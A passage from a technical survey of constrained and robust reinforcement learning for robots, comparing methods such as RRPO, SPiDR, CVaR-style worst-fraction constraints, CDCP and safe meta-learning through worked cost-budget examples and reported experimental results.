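With a budget of 1.9, the robot needs x of about 0.42, which gives a reward of 1.727. At the best multiplier, about 2.45, the Lagrangian is 1.755 at both x = 0 and x = 1 and lower in between, so the gap is about 0.027. A policy that maximises the Lagrangian therefore never settles at 0.42. It switches between never docking, which exceeds the budget, and always trying to dock, which stays further under budget than necessary and earns less reward. These numbers differ from those in the paper's own illustration because no policy can meet the limit there.

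The gap closes if the robot can toss a weighted coin before each episode. With a 45% chance of always trying to dock and a 55% chance of never trying, its worst-case wear is exactly 1.9 and its worst-case reward is 1.755. This works whenever the adversary has to fix the dynamics before the toss. The worst-case reward is then concave in the mixing weights and the worst-case cost is convex, so the gap is zero if some mixture keeps its worst-case cost strictly below the limit. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) proves that its version of the problem has no gap, and Ma, Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to its different set of policies.

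Multiplier methods can find safe policies even when the gap is positive. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues alternates between a policy step and a multiplier step, and caps the multiplier at 2/(ζ(1 − γ)), where ζ is the margin in Slater's condition. They prove that it converges to a policy that no small change can improve and that meets the limit under all the dynamics in the set, though its reward may be below the best possible. They criticize two 2020 methods for putting worst-case values into a standard policy update that assumes fixed dynamics. The worst dynamics change with the policy, so the update may not improve the policy.

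Ma, Chen and colleagues drop the multiplier. Their method, RRPO, applies the CRPO rule to worst-case estimates of reward and cost, and treats the best reward so far as one more limit:

- If a cost is over its limit, the next step lowers that cost.
- If the costs comply but the reward has dropped below its previous best, the next step raises the reward.
- If everything complies, RRPO saves the policy and its reward becomes the new target.

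In a grid-world test, a short path to the target runs past squares that reset the agent to the start, and a longer path avoids them. The agents were trained on a grid where every move succeeded and tested on a slippery one. RRPO learned the longer path, while ordinary CRPO learned the short one.

RRPO's guarantee bounds both its reward shortfall and its violation after T iterations by a term that shrinks as 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, the diameter of the uncertainty set. The diameter is the largest distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between two possible next-state distributions for the same state and action. In the docking example it is 0.5. More training does not reduce the second term, so the guarantee is weakest for wide uncertainty sets, where robustness matters most. An earlier version of the paper left out the second term, and Ma, Chen and colleagues added it after a discussion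 during peer review.

They compare RRPO with a method by Kitamura and colleagues that has no such term. For a given reward target, that method reduces the largest violation, and a binary search finds the highest target that a policy can reach while meeting the constraints. Halving its error takes 16 times as many iterations, while halving the part of RRPO's error that shrinks with more iterations takes four times as many.

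### SPiDR: pessimism over randomised simulators

Many roboticists use a simpler approach called domain randomisation, in which they train one policy in many simulators with randomly varied physical parameters, such as friction and motor strength. If they add a cost limit, they normally apply it to the average cost over simulators. The real robot is then one more task, and it may not exactly match any of the simulators.

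*SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) gives an example in which an agent that meets its budget in simulation exceeds it in reality, even though every simulator is nearly right. At the start, the agent chooses between two actions. Each leads either to a state that earns 1 and costs 1 at every later step, or to one that earns and costs nothing. The first action leads to the costly state with probability 0.6 in simulation and 0.7 in reality, and the second with probability 0.5 in simulation and 0.6 in reality. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a budget of 5.4, the first action exactly meets the budget in simulation and earns more, so the agent learns to take it. Its real cost is 6.3, whereas the second action would have met the budget. All the simulators in this example are identical, so a worst-task constraint over them would fail in the same way.

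Their method starts from a bound on the real cost:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_\xi}\big[D_W(s,a)\big].$$

Here ξ is a simulator's parameters, and d_ξ is the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits in that simulator. D_W(s,a) is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, which is the average distance between them when they are paired as closely as possible. L is the fastest rate at which expected future cost can change as the state changes. The real cost can therefore exceed the simulated average only to the extent that the policy visits states where the simulator is wrong.

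Since nobody knows the real dynamics in advance, SPiDR estimates the error from the disagreement between simulators. At each step, n simulators predict the next state from the same state and action. SPiDR adds up the variances of the predictions over all the components of the state, calls the total v, and replaces the cost c with

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a).$$

In this formula, λ is a fixed weight that the designer chooses, not a multiplier that training adjusts. If three simulators predict that the robot will be 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres along a corridor, the variance is 0.027. If they predict 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 metres, the variance is about 400 times smaller. The policy trains under the ordinary averaged constraint, with the new cost replacing the old one, so any CMDP method will work.

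### What SPiDR guarantees

By the bound above, if the penalty is at least as large as the true simulation error in every state, any policy that meets the penalised constraint also meets the real budget. It is harder to establish whether the variance is a good enough proxy for the error. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error is at most a constant times v plus a remainder. Part of this remainder shrinks as n grows, and part depends on how far the real dynamics are from the average of the simulators.

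The proof assumes that this distance is small, that the state space is bounded, and that the simulators' predictions always differ by some minimum amount. Given that minimum, a large enough λ can cover the remaining terms too. But the right λ depends on how wrong the simulators are, which can't be measured in simulation alone. If all of them leave out the same physical effect, they may agree closely on a wrong prediction. When the simulators are random, v also includes their ordinary noise, which doesn't indicate how wrong they are.

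As and colleagues choose λ partly by experiment. They start with a large value, run the policy on the real robot, and lower λ until the measured cost is close to the budget. They argue that the first run is safe if the initial value is large enough. However, the guarantee assumes that some policy meets the penalised constraint, and there may be none if λ is very large.

The same bound applies if we replace the real robot with one of the simulators. A penalty that covers the difference between any two simulators therefore keeps the cost within budget in each of them, even though the constraint only limits the average cost. Tightening the averaged budget by the largest difference in cost between tasks has the same effect. SPiDR's penalty is more selective, because it only tightens the constraint for policies that visit states where the simulators differ. On a real remote-controlled car, As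 and colleagues also tried tightening the budget by a fixed amount. Even with a training budget of zero, the car exceeded the limit, because the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met that budget.

### SPiDR in simulation and on robots

The simulated tests covered six tasks, including walking, running and driving a car. The test simulator always differed from the training ones. In most tasks, it changed a parameter that training had kept fixed, such as a mass or a motor's strength. In the car task, the training simulator used a simplified model and the test simulator added tyre forces and motor dynamics. SPiDR met the limit on all six tasks, while neither ordinary domain randomisation nor training in a single simulator met it on any.

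As and colleagues also tried wider domain randomisation in the car task, varying the throttle parameter between 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0.4 and 0.6. The policy still exceeded the limit. A wider range does not add physics that every simulator lacks, and a policy can still meet the limit on average while exceeding it in the worst cases.

The hardware tests used the remote-controlled car, with five trials per policy, and the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, with ten. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn, and each step incurred a cost of 1 if any joint came close to the end of its range. On both machines, domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR met it in both. The tests used the procedure above to choose λ, so they are stronger evidence that some λ works than that a designer can pick the right one before the first trial.

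As and colleagues also compared SPiDR with RAMU, a method by Queeney and Benosman that applies a risk measure to uncertainty about the dynamics. On the Go1, RAMU followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR never fell. However, RAMU trained in a single simulator, so the comparison does not isolate the difference between the two kinds of pessimism. As and colleagues think the single simulator is the main reason RAMU failed, but they did not test it with domain randomisation.

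### Worst-fraction constraints

Between the average and the maximum, a designer can limit the average cost over the costliest fraction α of tasks. In the ten-task shortcut example, with a budget of 0.1, the best policies are:

| Tasks in the constraint | Average gain | Cost in task 1 | Cost in each other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The costliest one | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The costliest two | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
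| The costliest five | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All ten | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Extending the constraint from one task to two barely changes the gain, but it doubles the cost in task 1, and the policy stops taking the other nine shortcuts. Beyond two tasks, the gain and the cost in task 1 rise together, and that cost reaches ten times the budget when the constraint covers all the tasks.

When costs are never negative, a task with probability w ≤ α can have a cost of at most αd/w, compared with d/w under an averaged constraint. If α is 5%, a building that accounts for 1% of trips can have a cost of up to five times the budget d, instead of a hundred times.

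The constraint also limits how many tasks can exceed the budget d. If a fraction α or more of the tasks exceeded d, the average cost of the costliest fraction α would exceed d too, so fewer than a fraction α can exceed it. With α at 10%, this rules out the robot that is slightly over its limit in nine buildings out of ten, which an averaged constraint allows.

The average over the costliest fraction is the conditional value at risk, taken over tasks. For training, it helps to write the constraint with an extra number t:

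$$\min_t\Big[\,t+\frac1\alpha\sum_i p_i\max\big(0,\ C_i(\pi)-t\big)\Big]\le d.$$

At the minimum, t is the cost that separates the costliest fraction α of tasks from the rest, and only tasks above t add to the sum. An algorithm can sample a batch of tasks, estimate each one's cost, and penalise the policy for the costliest of them, using a single multiplier for any number of tasks. Averaging over several tasks makes the estimate less noisy than a maximum. With α at 1%, however, a batch of 100 tasks has only one in the costliest fraction, so the estimate is as noisy as a maximum.

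Two studies of single-task problems apply the same measure to episodes. One of them, *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2023), requires the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes to stay below 10. As that fraction gets smaller, fewer episodes exceed the limit. Pooling the episodes of many tasks would not show whether violations are concentrated in a few tasks. For example, if one trip in ten causes ten collisions in each of ten buildings, the worst tenth of all trips averages ten collisions. The result is the same if every trip in one building causes ten collisions and the other nine buildings have none. If we average within each building first, the worst building has a cost of 1 in the first case and 10 in the second.

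*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) estimates the average cost of the worst fraction of episodes from the mean and standard deviation, as if costs followed a normal distribution. For the worst half of episodes, the estimate is the mean plus about 0.8 standard deviations. Using this method across tasks would be risky because it can underestimate the worst tasks' cost when one task has a high cost and the rest have none, which is the situation the constraint is supposed to prevent. For example, if task 1 has a cost of 1 and the other nine have none, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The normal formula then estimates a cost of about 0.63 for the worst tenth of tasks, but the true cost is 1.

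RAMU is closer to a constraint over tasks, because its risk measure is taken over possible dynamics rather than episodes. It applies the measure inside the one-step updates that estimate future cost, so, like a rectangular adversary, it can combine bad dynamics from different tasks in one episode.

### Limits at every reachable state

A designer can go further than constraining the worst task by limiting expected future cost at every reachable state, as Zhou and colleagues do. If the state identifies the task, the reachable states include every task's starting state, so the constraint keeps each task within budget. It also applies in the middle of an episode. If a robot ends up in a crowded lobby once in a thousand trips, its expected cost from there on must be within the limit, even though the lobby hardly affects the task's average.

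This is still less strict than a ban on risky states. Zhou and colleagues give the example of two cars that have to get through a narrow corridor. Entering is riskier than giving way, and a rule applied to each state separately could forbid it. A limit on expected future cost allows a car to enter if it can then get through safely.

The exact solution would need a multiplier for every state and action. Zhou and colleagues' method, Objective Suppression, replaces these multipliers with a formula. It weights reward by exp(−κQ_C), where Q_C is a learned estimate of future cost and κ is a constant, and weights cost in proportion to Q_C. With κ at 5 and the other constants at 1, the effective multiplier is about 0.16 where Q_C is 0.1 and about 44 where it is 0.8. The policy therefore pursues reward in safe states and mostly avoids cost in dangerous ones.

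In a test with a simulated four-legged robot among moving obstacles, the method reduced collisions by 33%. It worked best when combined with Recovery RL, which hands control to a second policy near danger.

The formula only approximates the constraint. Training weights each state by how often the policy visits it, so a rare state gets extra weight only if its estimated cost is high. The budget also drops out of the update because Zhou and colleagues assume it is close to zero. The effective multiplier depends only on the estimated cost and does not keep rising while a limit is violated, so the designer has to tune the constants to meet a particular limit.

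## What stricter constraints cost in reward

In the ten-task shortcut example, replacing the averaged constraint with separate limits cut the average gain from 1.0 to 0.19, only because the policy could no longer use the slack in nine tasks to cover the shortcut in the other one. Stricter constraints can lower reward in two more ways. A task-blind policy has to be as careful in every task as the most dangerous one requires. A designer who doesn't know exactly how dangerous a task is will usually leave a safety margin, so the policy trains under a tighter limit than the real one.

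How to recover lost reward depends on why it was lost. Per-task constraints stop tasks from trading slack, and the reward lost this way can be recovered only by letting some tasks exceed their limits again. A policy that can recognise its task needs extra caution only in the dangerous tasks, and better measurements allow smaller safety margins.

### Nine dry floors and a slippery one

Suppose there are ten equally likely buildings, each with a shortcut that adds 1 to the reward, and a cost budget of 0.1. In nine buildings the floor is dry and the shortcut has an expected cost of 0.05. In the tenth the floor is slippery and the shortcut always ends in a collision, so its cost is 1.

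A task-blind robot takes the shortcut with the same probability x everywhere, at an average cost of

$$\frac{9\times 0.05+1}{10}\,x=0.145\,x.$$

With a budget of 0.1, a constraint on average cost allows x = 0.69. The robot then gains 0.69 in reward, but its cost in the slippery building is also 0.69, about seven times the budget. A worst-task constraint with the same budget allows only x = 0.1, which lowers the gain to 0.10 and the cost in each dry building to 0.005, a twentieth of the budget.

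A task-aware robot can take the shortcut on every trip over a dry floor, since the cost of 0.05 is within the budget of 0.1. With a limit on each building, it can also take the slippery shortcut 10% of the time, for an average gain of (9 + 0.1)/10 = 0.91. With an averaged constraint, the dry buildings contribute 0.045 to the average cost. The remaining 0.055 of the budget lets the robot take the slippery shortcut 55% of the time, which raises the average gain to 0.955.

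| Policy | Constraint | Average gain | Cost on the slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-blind | Averaged | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Task-blind | Worst-task | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Task-aware | Averaged | 0.955 | 0.55 |
| Task-aware | Per-task | 0.91 | 0.10 |

The stricter constraint removes about 85% of the task-blind robot's gain but less than 5% of the task-aware robot's. So most of the task-blind robot's loss comes from lacking information about which building it is in, which testing that robot alone would not show.

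The slippery building's multiplier also depends on whether the robot is task-aware. If that building's budget rises from 0.10 to 0.11, the task-blind robot can take the shortcut slightly more often in all ten buildings and gains 0.01 in reward. The task-aware robot changes its behaviour only in that building and gains 0.001. A designer who finds one dangerous task with a very large multiplier might therefore do better to add a floor sensor than to raise the budget.

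The original ten-task example had the reverse setup, with equal danger in every task and most of the reward in task 1. A task-blind policy there gains 0.19 under either constraint, while the stricter constraint lowers the task-aware policy's reward by 0.81. Giving up the slack trade lowers reward when a few tasks hold most of the reward, and not knowing the task lowers it when a few tasks hold most of the danger.

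Under an averaged constraint, the robot also earns less reward when it doesn't know the task (0.69) than when it does (0.955). That may be part of why *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) describes domain randomisation, which optimises an average over simulators, as often producing inefficient or conservative policies.

An imperfect sensor recovers much of the lost reward. Suppose it reads the floor correctly 90% of the time, whether the floor is dry or slippery, and the robot takes the shortcut whenever the reading is "dry". On the slippery floor, the sensor is wrong on one trip in ten, so the cost is 0.1, which is the limit. The average gain is 0.82. If the sensor is right only 80% of the time, the robot can take the shortcut on at most half of its "dry" readings without exceeding the limit, and the average gain drops to 0.37.

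### Margins for what the designer doesn't know

So far the designer has known the collision rate of each shortcut. Suppose instead that they estimate the rate on dry floors from test trips, and that it is the same in all nine dry buildings. One collision in 20 trips gives an estimate of 0.05, but a rate as high as 0.22 is consistent with the data at 95% confidence. To meet the budget with that confidence, the task-aware robot can take the dry shortcut only 46% of the time, and its gain falls from 0.91 to 0.43. Five collisions in 100 trips give the same estimate, but the upper limit drops to about 0.10 and the gain rises to 0.89, even though the floors haven't changed.

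*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives similar advice for randomised simulators. A policy trained across very different dynamics may behave conservatively even on the ordinary robot, so the designer should first measure the robot's dynamics as accurately as practical and then randomise only what remains uncertain.

Pessimism doesn't always lower performance, though. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies a standard control problem with a linear system and no separate safety limit. With little data, robust control, the pessimistic method, did better than domain randomisation because it could keep the system stable even when the estimates of the system's parameters were rough. As data accumulate, domain randomisation with a suitable sampling distribution approaches the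 best controller at the fastest possible rate.

A margin can also reduce reward more than necessary if the designer puts it in the wrong place. Suppose a robot's trip includes a hall and a ramp, and driving fast through either adds 1 to the reward and 0.04 to the expected cost in simulation. The simulators give the same cost for the hall, but the real cost on the ramp could be 0.08. The budget is 0.1. If the designer adds 0.04 to the ramp's cost, the robot always drives fast in the hall and does so on the ramp three-quarters of the time, for a gain of 1.75. If the designer tightens the whole budget instead, it has to fall to 0.06 in case the robot drives fast more often on the ramp than in the hall, and the gain is 1.5.

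SPiDR's penalty, like the extra cost on the ramp, applies only where the simulators disagree. As and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty still rules out some good policies, including ones that would earn high reward in places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

### Nine driving tasks learned from recorded data

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CDCP*, trained single policies on nine tasks in the MetaDrive driving simulator. The tasks combine three road scenarios, labelled easy, medium and hard, with sparse, medium and dense traffic. Training was offline, meaning the algorithms learned only from recorded drives. The problem formulation gives each task its own cost limit, which was 25 for every task in the main experiment.

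They found no existing method for this combination, so they adapted five others for comparison. MTCPQ, MTCOptiDICE and MTCDT are single-task safe methods with the task's identity added to the input. CMTDD and CMTDiff had no safety limit, so they added a cost condition. The table gives the results over three random seeds.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Highest cost in any task | Tasks over 25 |
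|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCPQ | −3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| CMTDD | 64 | 21.5 | 24.1 | 0 |
| MTCDT | 108 | 22.2 | 37.0 | 3 |
| MTCOptiDICE | 178 | 39.8 | 57.4 | 8 |
| CMTDiff | 247 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 5 |
| CDCP | 270 | 23.1 | 25.2 | 1 |

Two of the adapted methods, MTCPQ and CMTDD, met the limit in every task. MTCPQ's reward was negative, and its results are identical in sparse, medium and dense traffic, which suggests that the car barely moves. With CMTDD the car did drive, but the reward was only about a quarter of CDCP's. The other three adapted methods got higher rewards but exceeded the limit, MTCOptiDICE in eight of the nine tasks.

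CDCP earned the highest reward of all the methods while exceeding the limit in one task by 0.2, which is well within the noise. The constraint therefore doesn't explain most of the reward that CMTDD and MTCPQ lost. Missing task information doesn't explain it either, since both methods receive the task's identity.

Guan and colleagues blame the learning algorithms. Several of them estimate each action's future reward and cost from recorded data, and these estimates are unreliable for actions the recorded drivers seldom took. With nine tasks, more estimates can be wrong, and a method that compensates by being pessimistic can end up avoiding almost every action. This is a reasonable explanation for MTCPQ but not for CMTDD, which generates actions in much the same way as CDCP and still earned 64.

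MTCDT is the clearest case of a method that looks safe on average but violates the limit on some tasks. Its average cost of 22.2 is under the limit, but its costs on the three easy-road tasks are 31, 33 and 37. Lower costs on the other six tasks bring the average down.

### How CDCP sets a limit for each task

CDCP has no multiplier. It uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a short sequence of driving actions is left. During training, the model learns to predict the noise in recorded action sequences, given the recent states, a description of the task, and the reward and cost that the rest of the recorded drive went on to collect. In testing, the designer supplies the reward and cost they want. With ε_R for the prediction given the reward request, ε_C for the one given the cost request and ε_∅ for the one given neither, each step removes

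$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+\kappa\big[(\epsilon_R-\epsilon_\varnothing)+(\epsilon_C-\epsilon_\varnothing)\big],$$

where κ sets how strongly the requests steer the result. As the car drives, the algorithm subtracts the cost it has already run up from the request. Because the limit enters only at this stage, the designer can change it after training and choose a different one for each task. But it remains a request. If few recorded drives combine high reward with low cost, the model may generate actions that exceed it.

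The task description consists of a sentence about the road and traffic, encoded by a language model, and a short excerpt from an expert's drive. When Guan and colleagues removed it, average reward fell and average cost rose slightly above the limit. They also trained a policy on the six tasks with sparse or medium traffic and tested it in dense traffic, with only the task description to guide it. On the medium road, the policy earned a reward of 230 at a cost of 22.4, compared with 238 at a cost of 18.8 when that task was part of its training.

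### Averaged and pessimistic training in control tasks

*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) compares several ways of preparing for unknown dynamics on five simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and running on four legs. All the methods used the same constrained algorithm. Each episode had 1,000 steps with a cost of 0 or 1 per step, and the budget for an episode's total cost was 100 on every task. Queeney and Benosman trained the policies with five random seeds, then tested them in environments with different pole lengths, torso lengths or torso densities.

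| Training | Tests within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One environment, ordinary constraint | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation over the tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation over another parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU with a plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU weighted towards bad outcomes | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversary that interferes in training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

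Reward and cost are relative to the first row. Compared with the better version of domain randomisation, the risk-averse version of RAMU earned 5% less reward and stayed within budget in four percentage points more of the tests. The policies trained against an adversary earned 8% less reward and stayed within budget in six percentage points more. None of the methods came close to meeting the limit in every environment, so these figures show the reward lost for somewhat safer policies, not for a per-task guarantee.

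Domain randomisation had an advantage in this comparison because its better version trained on the middle half of the parameter values later used in the tests, according to *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023), which uses the same set-up. RAMU and the adversarial method collected their data in a single environment. When domain randomisation varied the wrong parameter, its reward advantage nearly vanished and its safety fell to about the level of a method with no preparation for changes in the environment.

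The two RAMU rows are a fairer test of pessimism, because both versions train in the same environment with the same imagined variations. For each observed step, RAMU generates five alternative next states, changing each component of the movement by up to 20% in either direction. The plain version weights the five equally, while the risk-averse version sorts them and gives the worst about 46% of the weight. The risk-averse version had lower cost and slightly higher reward, 1.08 against 1.05.

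Stricter training can apparently raise reward, at least when test conditions differ from training conditions. RAMU applies pessimism to reward as well as cost, so its policies are also trained for conditions in which rewards are hard to get. This benefit would probably be smaller in the original environment, where that preparation isn't needed, but the summary figures don't list reward there separately.

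On their remote-controlled car, As and colleagues also found that the more cautious policy got more reward. The policy from ordinary domain randomisation drove fast and often overshot its target, while the SPiDR policy drove more slowly and stopped where it should. On the four-legged robot, the two policies lost similar amounts of reward when they moved from simulation to hardware. In four of the six simulated tasks, SPiDR's reward was competitive with the best achievable in the test environment.

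They also measured the gap between the penalty and the error it had to cover. The penalty was larger in all six simulated tasks, as safety requires. In the humanoid walking task the two were almost equal, and this was one of the tasks where the reward stayed competitive. That fits the hall-and-ramp example, in which a margin wastes reward only if it is unnecessarily large or misplaced.

How much reward SPiDR loses also depends on the penalty weight λ. In a pole-balancing task, a weight of 0.6 kept the cost within budget for every range of motor strength that As and colleagues tried, but lowered the reward for some of those ranges. The researchers tuned λ on the real robots, so SPiDR's hardware rewards are near its best.

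Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), one of whom also worked on SPiDR, provide a partly independent check in *RobustRLlib*. They trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer without pushing its joints too close to their limits. Ordinary domain randomisation and SPiDR both reached 99.6% on task performance, but SPiDR stayed within the cost budget in 84% of episodes and domain randomisation in none.

On this task, then, adding a safety constraint barely reduced reward. But the version of domain randomisation tested has no cost limit at all, so the comparison shows the effect of adding a constraint, not of making one stricter. On the other task, a humanoid robot walking with delayed actions, the two highest-scoring policies stayed upright only about a quarter of the time.

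Two papers on worst-case constraints also leave out the averaged policy. The grid-world test by Ma, Chen and colleagues and the car-racing test in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* both compare against a non-robust baseline, so they test only whether preparing for changed dynamics helps. An averaged constraint over the same set of dynamics might have captured much of that benefit.

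### Comparing rewards at equal cost

Two methods with the same budget often incur different costs, and a reward comparison then favours the one with the higher cost. In the RAMU experiments, domain randomisation incurred 41% more cost than the risk-averse method, so some of its extra reward came from the larger total cost rather than from how it distributed that cost across environments.

Guan and colleagues' tests with other limits show how large this effect can be.

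| Limit | CDCP reward | CDCP average cost | CMTDiff reward | CMTDiff average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 286 | 29.3 | 278 | 33.9 |
| 25 | 270 | 23.1 | 247 | 30.3 |
| 20 | 254 | 19.9 | 223 | 26.4 |
| 0 | 164 | 1.3 | 169 | 13.4 |

At a cost of about 30, CDCP's reward is about 39 higher than CMTDiff's. CDCP's reward was 286 with a limit of 30, and CMTDiff's was 247 with a limit of 25, where its average cost was about 30. With a limit of 30, CMTDiff's reward was 278, only 8 below CDCP's, but its average cost was 33.9. With a limit of 0, CMTDiff's reward was slightly higher than CDCP's, but its cost was ten times as high.

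The CDCP columns also show how much reward falls as the limit tightens in all tasks at once. Reward drops by about 3.4 units for each unit of cost avoided when the limit goes from 30 to 20, and by about 4.8 when it goes from 20 to 0. This increase is what diminishing returns would predict.

These figures are averages over the nine tasks, so they don't directly show how much reward is lost by bringing every task under the limit. In the main experiment, CMTDiff's worst task had 1.5 times its average cost. If that ratio stays the same at tighter limits, the average cost has to fall to about 16.6 before the worst task reaches 25. Interpolating between the last two rows gives a reward of about 182 at that point, compared with 217 at an average cost of 25. By this rough estimate, moving from an averaged to a worst-task constraint lowers CMTDiff's reward by about 16%.

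The true figure is probably lower, because this calculation tightens the limit in all nine tasks, while a designer could leave it unchanged in the four that already complied. The figure is also uncertain because it uses the best model from each of three seeds, and the averages for CMTDiff vary by about 24 either way.

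## Adapting to a new task from a policy that is safe in all of them

A policy that is safe in every task is more cautious than most tasks require. In the example with nine dry floors and one slippery one, a robot that could not tell which building it was in would have to limit the shortcut to 10% of its trips to keep its cost to 0.1 in every building. If it knew the floor was dry, it could take the shortcut on every trip at a cost of 0.05, and its gain would rise from 0.1 to 1.

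The robot can work out which floor it is on without exceeding the limit. It takes the shortcut on one trip in ten, which stays within the limit even on the slippery floor, where the shortcut always ends in a collision. One shortcut without a collision therefore proves that the floor is dry, and the robot can take the shortcut every time from then on. On a dry floor this usually takes about ten trips. On the slippery floor the robot keeps taking the shortcut on one trip in ten.

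In several constrained meta-reinforcement learning methods, the agent learns a policy in simulation that is safe in every task. It starts with this policy in the new task, then moves towards that task's best policy through a series of policies that all stay within the constraint budget.

### A safe step when the task is known

Xu and Zhu train a starting policy with a separate limit for every task and then adapt it to a new task τ in steps. Each step has an explicit solution:

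$$\pi_\tau(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(f(s,a)+\frac1\eta\Big(A_\tau(s,a)-\sum_j u_j\,A^{c}_{\tau,j}(s,a)\Big)\Big).$$

Here f(s,a) is the current policy's score for action a in state s. The advantage A_τ is how much more reward the action brings in task τ than the policy's average, and A^c_{τ,j} is the same for the j-th cost. The multipliers u_j are zero for limits that don't restrict the step. A larger η makes the policy move less, and η grows with the multipliers, so the policy moves less when a limit restricts it.

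Suppose η is 1 and the robot starts with a 10% chance of taking the shortcut. On a dry floor the limit doesn't bind, so each step multiplies the odds of the shortcut by e, about 2.7, and the probability rises from 10% to 23%, 45%, 69%, 86% and 94%. On the slippery floor the robot is already at its limit. The Lagrange multiplier is 1, which exactly cancels the shortcut's reward, so the probability stays at 10%.

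Xu and Zhu show that if the current policy complies in the new task and the designer chooses suitable constants for η, the step has a solution, and the new policy complies with a reward at least as high as before. The next step can then start from the new policy, so every policy during adaptation complies, a property they call anytime safety.

The explicit formula also reduces the computation needed for training. Xu and Zhu can differentiate it directly, without the differentiable convex programming that Meta-CPO needs, and they avoid second derivatives.

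Their near-optimality theorem lets the designer trade safety for a stronger reward guarantee by choosing ε between 0 and κR. R measures how widely the tasks are spread, and κ is a constant that depends on the discount factor and the size of the cost advantages. In every task, the adapted policy exceeds its budget by at most κR − ε. The theorem compares the adapted policies' average reward with that of the best policies that stay ε below each budget. If κR is 0.3 and every budget is 1, setting ε to 0.3 guarantees strict compliance but compares reward only with policies limited to a cost of 0.7, while setting ε to 0 compares reward with the true optimum but allows costs of up to 1.3.

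The guarantee is informative only if the tasks are similar, because κ contains the factor 4γ/(1 − γ)², which is 360 when γ is 0.9 and 39,600 when γ is 0.99. If κR is larger than the budget and costs can't be negative, no policy can keep its cost κR below the budget, so the strict version has no policy to compare with.

Xu and Zhu tested the method on three running or walking robots (Half-Cheetah, Humanoid and Hopper) and three collision-avoidance tasks (Car-Circle, Point-Button and Point-Circle). They report higher reward than earlier safe meta-learning methods, full compliance with the limits, and up to 70% faster training and 50% faster testing. The timing comparison included Meta-CPO, MAML with a cost penalty, and a meta-learning version of CRPO. The plots for Half-Cheetah and Point-Circle show the highest cost in any test task over 15 adaptation steps.

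According to Ni and Kamgarpour, the safety and improvement guarantees assume that the test task is known. The formula needs the advantages in the actual task, but a robot in a new building has only estimates. Suppose the shortcut there causes a collision 40% of the time. The robot would still have a 36% chance of taking it twice without a collision. It would then estimate a cost of zero and move towards taking the shortcut on every trip, which would cause four times as many collisions as the budget allows.

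*All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* concerns tasks that arrive in sequence. It treats choosing the starting parameters for the next task as a separate reinforcement learning problem, with tasks as the states and starting parameters as the actions. This lets it reuse old data when learning how to choose these parameters.

### A library of tasks

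Ni and Kamgarpour drop the assumption that the task is known. Their agent knows only that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks, and it has to gather the information it needs while staying safe.

The distance between two tasks is the largest of the differences in their rewards, costs, starting states and next-state probabilities. The covering number is the smallest number of tasks whose neighbourhoods of radius ε together contain a share 1 − δ of the task distribution. If ε corresponds to a difference of 0.05 in floor friction, six tasks cover the range from 0.2 to 0.8. If payload also needs six values, covering both takes 36 tasks, and ten such parameters would take about 60 million. If nearly all floors have a friction between 0.45 and 0.55, one task is enough to cover them.

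Training takes place in a simulator:

1. Sample N tasks.
2. Find the task whose neighbourhood contains the most uncovered samples and add it to the covering set. Repeat until at most a fraction 3δ of the samples remain uncovered.
3. If N is too small to estimate the coverage reliably for a set of this size, double it and start again.
4. Learn a near-optimal policy for each task in the set, and record its reward and cost there.
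5. Learn one safe policy that complies in every task of the set with a margin ξ, using the most-violated-task step or a similar method. Record its reward and cost in each task.

The last step needs the simultaneous Slater condition. The result is a library with one entry per covering task. Each entry holds a candidate policy, its predicted reward and cost, and the predicted reward and cost of the safe policy in the same task. A candidate may be unsafe in other tasks and may slightly exceed the budget even in its own.

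The neighbourhoods have to be small compared with the safety margin ξ. A policy's expected cost can differ by up to Lε between two tasks at distance ε, where L = 1/(1 − γ) + 2γ/(1 − γ)². When γ is 0.9, L is 190, and the theory requires ε to be at most about ξ/1,500.

### Mixing in a better policy

In the real task, the agent picks the candidate with the highest predicted reward but first runs only the safe policy. It compares the average reward and cost of these episodes with the predictions for the safe policy in the candidate's task. If the averages differ from the predictions by more than chance and training error can explain, the agent discards the candidate without running it. For example, if the safe policy skids more than predicted for a dry floor, the agent rules out the dry-floor candidate.

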